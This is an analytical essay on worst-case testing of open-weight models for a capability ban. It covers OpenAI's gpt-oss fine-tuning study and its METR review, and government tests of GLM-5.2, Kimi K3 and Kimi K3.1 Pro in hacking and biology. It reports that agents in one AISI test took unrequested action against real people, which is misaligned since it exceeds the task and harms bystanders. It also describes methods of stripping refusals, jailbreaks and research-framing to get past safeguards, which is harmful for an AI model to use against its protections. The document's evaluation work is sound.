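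OpenAI wanted to know whether a fine-tuned gpt-oss could reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. High works much like a legal threshold, though it isn't one. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, toward creating a known biological threat.

OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI self-improvement, which the framework also covers. The researchers thought gpt-oss was far from High in self-improvement, and that more training would add little because its earlier training had already included a great deal of software and research work. They may be right, but a regulator enforcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would want that test, because the bill's first "precursor" trait is the capacity to automate AI research.

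### The assumed attacker

The researchers were unusually explicit about the resources they assumed an attacker would have. The attacker has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used the training system behind its own reasoning models, which is probably better than anything the assumed attacker would have.

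The budget is generous. Renting the processors for the time it took to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $6 million at $3 an hour. An attacker near the top of the seven-figure range could pay for the whole training run, and would lack only the expertise, the data and the money for failed experiments. The fine-tuned model didn't reach High, and the large budget makes that result stronger evidence. If it had reached High, OpenAI could have argued that an attacker with that much money didn't need gpt-oss.

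OpenAI set no limit on the attacker's time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing, including time horizon, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. Time horizon matters for the hacking results because the score depends heavily on how many times the attacker can try.

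### Biology: close to o3, mixed against experts

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding answers that complied. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the score on a test of graduate-level science stayed the same, so the training hadn't damaged the model. OpenAI then trained it further on biology and on using a web browser.

OpenAI compared the result with a non-refusing version of o3, which was one of its best closed models at the time. It also included three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and human experts in the comparison. The table combines the study's findings with the expert scores in the model card.

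| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice on things mostly known to people in the field) | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answer | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
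| ProtocolQA (finding mistakes in published lab protocols) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (finding mistakes in unpublished lab protocols) | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Below | Clearly above |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

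OpenAI's two documents report different results for the tacit knowledge test. In the study, the fine-tuned model scored a point above o3, but in the model card OpenAI describes o3 as the highest scorer. Zhang reports a third result, with gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3. OpenAI tested a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss for the study and the released one for the card, which may explain the difference. A gap of about a point is too small to matter in any case, so it is sensible to treat the two models as level on this test.

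How a model compares with human experts depends on the baseline used. A score of 70% on the tacit knowledge test, for example, would beat a strong individual expert but fall short of the score for the group's most common answers. The card describes 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, while the study describes it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Anyone enforcing a ban would have to choose and define one baseline before seeing the results.

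TroubleshootingBench is also small. OpenAI compared models and people on 52 questions, one for each protocol. With so few questions, chance in which ones were included gives scores around 36% a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A model that scores 30% may therefore be worse or better at troubleshooting than the experts, who scored 36.4%.

### How much gpt-oss added to other open models

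OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology at most slightly. On most of the tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

The researchers admit that they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, and did not give the rivals the same tools, so the comparison underestimated what an attacker could get from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3. A fine-tuned Kimi K2 would presumably have scored higher than the ordinary one, which would leave gpt-oss adding even less. This flaw doesn't weaken the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but OpenAI never measured the difference under equal training, and a regulator would want that measurement.

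The conclusion also depended on when OpenAI finished testing. When the project began, DeepSeek R1 was the main open model for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and according to OpenAI, they were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, it would have reported that the same model beat its main open rival by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests.

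The researchers warn that small gains over a series of releases could add up to High capability, and that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, nevertheless puts more weight on the comparison. Its abstract ends with the researchers' belief that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, while the original ended with the statement that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

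### Cybersecurity: little change

To train and test gpt-oss on hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor exploits a flaw in a program or breaks a code to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the model on 264 of the easier challenges and kept the professional ones for the test. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and ended 3 percentage points below o3's.

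OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model has to complete a chain of steps from first entry to final goal. It rated four of the networks easy and one medium, and expected a human professional to solve all five. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0%. The study suggests that some models succeeded with hints, while the card reports that none did. Differences between the copies of gpt-oss can't easily explain this disagreement, because both statements cover all the models.

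Those zeros are good evidence that none of the models was close to a professional. They can't be used to measure the effect of the fine-tuning, since a model could improve and still score zero. The true success rate could also be above zero, because OpenAI describes 30 trials for each test, and 30 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 10% per attempt.

On the professional challenges, a model got credit if any of 12 attempts succeeded. That is more lenient than an average score, but real attackers can retry as well, perhaps many more than 12 times. To estimate how far retrying could take them, the researchers fitted this formula to their results:

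share of challenges solved in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α (alpha) reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. Suppose p is 20%. If the attempts were independent, α would be 1 and a model would solve 93% of challenges within 12 attempts. In practice a model that fails a challenge once will probably fail it again in the same way. If α is 0.3, 12 attempts are worth only about two independent ones and the model solves 38% of challenges, while 367 attempts are worth about six and it solves 73%. (The 20% and the 0.3 are invented.)

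OpenAI's fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges at 367 attempts. The card mentions 16 runs per challenge. If the curve was fitted to those runs, the estimate extrapolates to more than 20 times as many attempts and could be far off.

The researchers think 367 attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private, but would probably deter one who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system. That seems right. Money is certainly no obstacle, since 367 attempts would cost about $1,100 if each took an hour on one processor rented at $3 an hour. By OpenAI's own estimate, then, its assumed attacker could get gpt-oss to score 75% on these challenges. Under a ban with a threshold of, say, 60%, whether the model was in breach would depend on how many attempts the rules allowed.

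### Why biology scores rose and hacking scores didn't

The researchers attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Refusals mattered mainly on the long written questions, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer and the fine-tuned one beat the experts. The other three tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and gpt-oss rarely refused to answer them, so the gains there probably came more from the browser.

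A capability ban has to distinguish answers that were latent in the released model and appeared once its refusals were removed from answers that came partly from the web. Still, a realistic modification budget would include a browser. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions, which at least prevented the model from copying them.

Neither training to remove refusals nor adding a browser helped gpt-oss with hacking. The model had never refused the hacking challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, it didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%.

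Most of the model's mistakes were general rather than specific to hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misjudged when its tools would cut it off, ignored useful hints and abandoned promising approaches. The original training had already covered these general skills extensively, so the researchers weren't surprised that a little more hacking practice made no difference.

Their diagnosis is plausible, but it points to a weakness in the test. A good scaffold can reduce poor time management and clumsy tool use, and OpenAI acknowledges that its scaffolds were simple. It tried having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and training it on a stronger model's successful solutions, but neither raised the score by more than 4 points. It did not try a more elaborate scaffold that splits a job among several copies of a model, which other researchers had found helpful for hacking.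 GPT-4 Turbo's gains with the Naptime scaffold suggest how much the choice of scaffold could matter. OpenAI's hacking result is therefore decent evidence that fine-tuning doesn't help gpt-oss much, but weaker evidence about the most an attacker could get from the model.

### What halving the biology data did

Besides halving several biology datasets, OpenAI had removed hazardous documents from gpt-oss's training data with a filter it built for GPT-4o.

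To see whether the halving had made a difference, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data they had not halved. They used the same material to train o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. If the missing data had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology than its general ability would predict, but it did about as well as predicted.

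This is not very surprising, because a fact that appears in ten documents will still appear in about five after the cut, and a large model may need only a few. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document their filter flagged. The two results are compatible, and the gpt-oss result shouldn't count heavily against filtering in general.

O4-mini is also a poor control. It differs from gpt-oss in more than its biology data, and any of the other differences could have hidden a modest effect of that data. The comparison is also weak evidence about the filter for hazardous documents, because OpenAI took that filter from an earlier model and may have used it on o4-mini's data too.

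The researchers suggest that if removing the data did so little, an attacker may not gain much by putting it back. But they also list as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents could raise the model's scores further. Both can be true, because the halved datasets are general biology and the filtered documents are the hazardous part. Restoring those documents is probably the most important modification missing from the biology test, and OpenAI was in the best position to try it because it had made the filter and knew better than any outsider what it removed.

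OpenAI couldn't use the halved data to argue that a tester had taught gpt-oss its biology, because its own comparison showed no sign that halving the data had reduced the model's knowledge of it.

### Other gaps OpenAI admits

The training material was small and had gaps. It included plenty of code-breaking exercises but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, which a serious attacker would most like to find. The biology tests cover steps that might hold an attacker back, such as fixing a failed experiment, but don't measure whether a novice with the model could complete the whole project. Some scores have margins of error several points wide, so the researchers couldn't always tell whether one model was better than another.

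Using more computing power per question, by having many copies of the model answer the same biology question and taking the most common answer, didn't improve scores. This rules out one easy way for an attacker to improve on the published results.

All of these gaps except the last would tend to make the measured scores lower than the best an attacker could achieve. OpenAI makes the same point about hacking in the model card, calling the results likely "lower bounds on model capability".

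### METR's review

Before running the final tests, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR to comment on its methods. METR published an account of its part in October 2025.

In the review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, that concerned catastrophic risks, and that would improve elicitation or add tests. METR saw an early draft of the study, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run in which OpenAI had fine-tuned o4-mini instead of gpt-oss. METR didn't fine-tune gpt-oss or give an opinion on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

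METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It says OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, but METR itself counts eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. Some of the advice improved the test. OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' scores, then retested all the models. It also added training on finding errors in lab protocols, the skill in which models were furthest behind the experts.

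METR counts one recommendation as only partly addressed, which was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High capability and the reasons for them. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, its reasoning or how it had registered them.

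METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It reports that OpenAI had it remove one passage from the discussion of the criteria for High, which compared the published study with an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### Why the private thresholds matter

OpenAI's public argument about biology relies mainly on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the judgment about o3 being correct, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

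It also leaves little room for error, because o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. (OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed model, as High in biology.) A model that roughly matches o3 on SecureBio's tests is therefore probably not far below High, and an attacker with better data or tools might raise it to that level.

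So a great deal depended on ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to drop it from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that ProtocolQA measures something its other tests don't and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. That answer is reasonable, but it meant the criteria, which nobody outside OpenAI could read, still included a test that every model was failing. Results on the new TroubleshootingBench support OpenAI's position, since all the models fell short of experts on that test too.

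OpenAI published the expert scores and calls the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench an indicative threshold. But it hasn't explained how many such thresholds a model must pass, or whether a very high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. The standard for hacking is also unclear. The study gives 367 attempts as the number needed to reach 75% on professional challenges. A caption refers to a "50% professional human level", but the main text states that the researchers had no human baseline.

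### Checking the result from outside

Anyone can download gpt-oss and try to beat OpenAI's scores, which is an advantage over a closed model. But outsiders can't repeat the same test, because OpenAI described its training only in general terms and kept the fine-tuned models to itself, both sensible precautions against misuse. The training system, some of the biology data, the tacit knowledge questions and the version of o3 that doesn't refuse are also internal.

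ProtocolQA and the capture-the-flag challenges come from public sources, so an outside team could reproduce those tests fairly closely. Suppose the team fine-tuned gpt-oss and scored 60% on ProtocolQA, above the experts' 54%. This would prove that OpenAI had underestimated what an attacker could do, but not that gpt-oss is High, because OpenAI could answer that its holistic judgment hadn't changed. If a law had set the threshold at 54% on ProtocolQA, with fine-tuning allowed, the same result would be strong evidence of a breach.

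A low score from the same team would only add one more failed attempt to OpenAI's, almost certainly with less money and weaker tools.

### Later tests by other developers

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other pre-release test like OpenAI's, but Thinking Machines has since reported one. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small with internal evaluations, tests by four outside organizations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

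Thinking Machines considers it important but not sufficient that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities. It also asked whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use, for example because the model handles more than text or is easy to customize. OpenAI had listed ease of use as something its scores might miss. But the release decision was based mainly on added risk, which normally wouldn't matter under a capability ban.

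Z.AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to give gpt-oss specialist hacking training to see what an attacker might achieve with it, whereas the ordinary version of GLM-5.3 already includes much of what a worst-case tester would try to add.

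*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published GLM-5.3's scores on CyberGym and another hacking benchmark, and delayed the weights by two weeks in a staggered release. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says this is the first time he knows of that a Chinese lab has publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

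A delay gives security partners time to fix the flaws a model finds, but it doesn't measure what the model could do after further training. In the framework Z.AI helped write three months later, Tse and colleagues call for testing that as well.

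## Government and independent tests of released open models

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public without the developer's permission. In 2026, government institutes in the United States and Britain and a few private groups tested several Chinese open-weight models. The testers could have removed the models' refusals and trained them further, but most ran the models as released. Scores from those runs are good evidence of what the unmodified models can do, but they may be well below what an attacker could get by modifying the models.

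### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's servers

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloaded them, ran the model on its own cloud servers and finished its report on July 8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

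CAISI ran its own copy of the model, so Z.AI couldn't block CAISI's questions with a filter or change the model during the tests. But a tester who sets up a large model badly can get scores that are too low. To check for this, CAISI reran two benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics, and reproduced Z.AI's published results.

CAISI used two main hacking benchmarks:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
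|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2's 21.4% is therefore a share of milestones, not the share of cases in which it took full control. CTF-Archive consists of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, each scored as solved or unsolved. Based on these and older benchmarks, CAISI puts GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

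On PortBench, a private programming test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.AI had claimed that the model's coding ability fell roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The gap to Opus 4.8 was smaller on the public SWE-bench Verified (75.3% against 87.1%). This difference is a good reason for a regulator to keep its own questions secret, although it doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions in training, because the two tests involve different work.

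For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI recommends. The prompt contains no mathematics and only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three tests, so it would have crossed a 95% threshold only with the prompt. Some of the gain may come from answers that were easier to grade rather than from better mathematics. CAISI knew about the prompt only because Z.AI had published it, and developers are unlikely to publish the best prompts for hacking.

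CAISI tested the closed models' abilities with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public gets them with those safeguards on. It left every model's safety training in place and states that it tested no versions with that training removed. The comparison is fair in that no model was protected by filters, but it doesn't reflect what attackers can get. An attacker can remove GLM-5.2's refusals and retrain it, but can't obtain Opus 4.8 with its filters off.

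Removing GLM-5.2's refusals probably wouldn't have changed its hacking scores much. CAISI checked ten ExploitBench tasks for refusals and found none, in up to 300 messages per task. The bigger omission from the testing is specialist training for hacking. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found that such training barely helped, but that is one result on a much smaller model.

### Refusing and being unable

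CAISI also measured how often GLM-5.2 refused requests, and two tests gave opposite results. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of the exploit-building tasks, possibly because they look like ordinary security work. A regulator who saw only the first result might think the model was safe to publish, even though anyone could use it to build exploits by leaving out the malicious purpose.

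The best jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's answers about hacking. A jailbreak can therefore make a model's answers less useful even as it reduces refusals, and a tester who only counts refusals would not detect this.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did. CAISI notes that this test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed but wrong answer would score well. The result is a reason to worry about GLM-5.2's refusals, but it isn't evidence about whether the model has a banned capability in biology.

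GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks given to it by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI nevertheless places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology tasks. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 must rest on partial runs or other people's scores, so it deserves less weight than CAISI's figures.

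Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works on terrorists' use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models in a 2026 pilot of its own benchmark. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight, and two of the 27 had no safety training. Each test was a single harmful request with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research and kept the technical content the same.

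The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Third parties had made both from open-weight models and posted them on ordinary download sites, so the testers didn't have to modify anything. For tampering, this test is closer to the worst case than CAISI's work on GLM-5.2. But a compliance rate only measures how often a model helps, so a model that answered every request badly would still score 100%.

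The pilot also assessed the quality of answers by comparing them with what a competent person could find through web searches. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. This is closer to a measure of ability, but one such answer out of an average of about 90 per model is a low bar. The result also doesn't show that anyone could carry out a whole project with a model's help.

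### Months behind the closed models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many months open models trail closed ones. It finds the leading closed model with scores closest to the open model's and counts the time between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

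The test included 70 short tasks. The easiest could be done by a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part was a set of simulated networks. In one called The Last Ones, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was slightly less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on this network was therefore more than seven months, which the headline range slightly understates.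 AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

Other estimates are similar, ranging from about four to eight months. CAISI's results imply that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open model.

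CAISI arrives at its overall comparisons with a statistical model from educational testing called item response theory. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ:

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates both from a large table of results, which lets it compare models that took different sets of tests. On its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. The stronger model's odds are then 10 to 4, so it solves the task 71% of the time.

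This method assumes that a single number captures a model's hacking ability, so two models with the same θ should do equally well on every task. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, gives a reason to doubt that. Irregular hosted GLM-5.2 itself and found it comparable to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in technical depth on short, well-defined tasks. But GLM-5.2 solved nothing in a suite of multi-stage attacks, where those closed models did better. It often finished the early stages but failed to carry that progress through the later ones. Those failures would matter more than an average score under a ban on models that can carry out a whole attack autonomously.

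CAISI, AISI and Irregular all found GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 on at least some tests, which makes a serious setup error unlikely. Their agreement is much weaker evidence about GLM-5.2's maximum performance, because all three tested the ordinary model and could have missed the same capabilities. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort at elicitation and that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do. AISI didn't try the alternatives, so "slightly" is a guess. When a model stalls on a network, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. A better scaffold might fix the second problem.

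Refusals had little effect on AISI's results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code), and AISI got around this by repeating the request a few times.

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, which puts cheap models at a disadvantage if the attacker is limited by money. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Many of those attempts would fail in the same way, but cheap open models would still tend to score higher under a modification budget set in dollars than they do in AISI's comparison.

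A capability ban sets an absolute threshold, so a regulator would use the lag between closed and open models mainly to forecast when open models will reach it. If the best closed models crossed the threshold in June, a lag of 4 to 7 months suggests an open model will cross it between October and January. AISI warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

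### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened its model Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The US and British institutes tested the hosted model together and published their results between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the estimates for other models.

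Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In CAISI's own report, GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark. Chance or a change in the setup could just about explain the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores, but a threshold of 23% would have put the model above the line in one test and below it in the other. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20.

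On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine ended at about step 15 on average. TechInformed points out that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 probably means completing less than half the work.

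Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. If a ban applied only to models that succeed at least half the time, Kimi K3 would probably not be in breach on this evidence.

If the ban covered any model that can complete an attack even once, the single success would be enough. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The testers had not trained the model, so Moonshot couldn't argue that they had taught it the skill. But the network was easy to attack because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its designers had deliberately included. A finding about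 "hardened critical infrastructure" would need a much harder test.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so the testers measured its ability fairly directly, though they didn't try to improve that ability.

Moonshot has since published the weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's hosted version with the official weights on another company's servers, a follow-up that the joint assessment couldn't include. Moonshot's version had a filter and used step-by-step reasoning, while the other had neither, so any difference in their answers could be due to the filter, the reasoning or the host. Turning reasoning off also tends to make a model less capable, whereas worst-case testers want the model at its most capable.

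### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The company says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The model is still very good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares it with one of the best closed models of June 2026 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than The Last Ones. One of the networks runs antivirus software on every machine and disables weaker login methods (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and a successful run cost about $42. It matched a model released four to five months earlier, counting from October or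 November, which is consistent with July's estimate of the lag.

This result alone isn't enough to determine how much effect Moonshot's data cut had, because that would require comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on the full data. Without one, a tester could at least fine-tune the published weights on hacking material and measure how quickly the scores rose. Fine-tuning seems more likely to matter here than for GLM-5.2, because Moonshot says it deliberately left out some training data.

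Faisal reports that AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through an interface, as released, and Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. Both models used the same agent setup and had no internet access. The Kimi result applies to the published weights only if the interface was running the same ones, which a developer could dispute. A company that removes hacking skills from a model before publishing it has an obvious reason to keep two versions. A regulator could check by downloading the weights and repeating a few of the tests.

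The best closed models have improved since June. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a harder network, in every run they completed, although its designers had not deliberately built a route to the target. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

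### Running and retraining very large models

Gpt-oss-120b fits on one processor, but the newest open models are far larger. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights. CAISI ran a compact version that stores each weight in one byte and takes up around 750 GB. It would fit on one standard machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $24 an hour if each processor rents for $3.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot publishes at a little over half a byte each, or about 1.5 terabytes in total. Downloading them would take about 33 hours on a 100-megabit connection, and running the model would take two of the same machines, which together cost about $48 an hour. The model is therefore beyond most hobbyists but well within reach of a company, a criminal group with some money or a government tester. TechInformed reports that the license's special conditions for large businesses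 don't apply to internal use, so the license isn't much of an obstacle either.

Retraining a model takes much more memory than running it. A common rule of thumb is that ordinary fine-tuning of every weight needs 16 bytes per weight, or about 45 terabytes for Kimi K3. That much memory requires roughly 320 H200 processors, which cost just under $1,000 an hour, or $160,000 for a week. OpenAI's gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, who could pay for this. It may be harder to find people who can keep a training run stable across 40 machines than to get the money.

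Cheaper methods train a small set of extra weights and leave the rest unchanged. In 2023, researchers used one of them to cut the refusal rate of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to about 1%, on a single graphics card for less than $200. Others have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. A model's size is therefore a weak obstacle to removing refusals, though it may be a stronger one to teaching new skills, which can take much more training.

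Model size may not remain an obstacle to testing for long. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as GLM-5.2. It still ranked first among open models on the hacking index that Barry describes. A tester who couldn't afford to retrain June's GLM-5.2 might be able to retrain August's GLM-5.3. Moonshot, however, is not making its models smaller. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the new model in the three-trillion-weight class.

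Testers also have to keep a capable model from doing real damage. In an AISI hacking test, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. AISI had allowed the access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. A model that doesn't refuse requests and has been trained further on hacking would need at least as much containment. But on a sealed network, the model can't reach the websites and downloadable tools that an attacker would let it use, which could lower its score.

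## Whether a breach is easier to prove for open models than for closed ones

If a government suspects a foreign company of breaching a capability ban, it can test an open-weight model without the company's permission and invite other countries to repeat the test. It can't do this with a closed model, though there are other ways to expose a breach. A developer can dispute a finding even when anyone can repeat the test.

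### Testing without consent

Outsiders tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon after its weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, 2026 (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). CAISI published an assessment on September 17, and Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published its own on September 29. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) also reports that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

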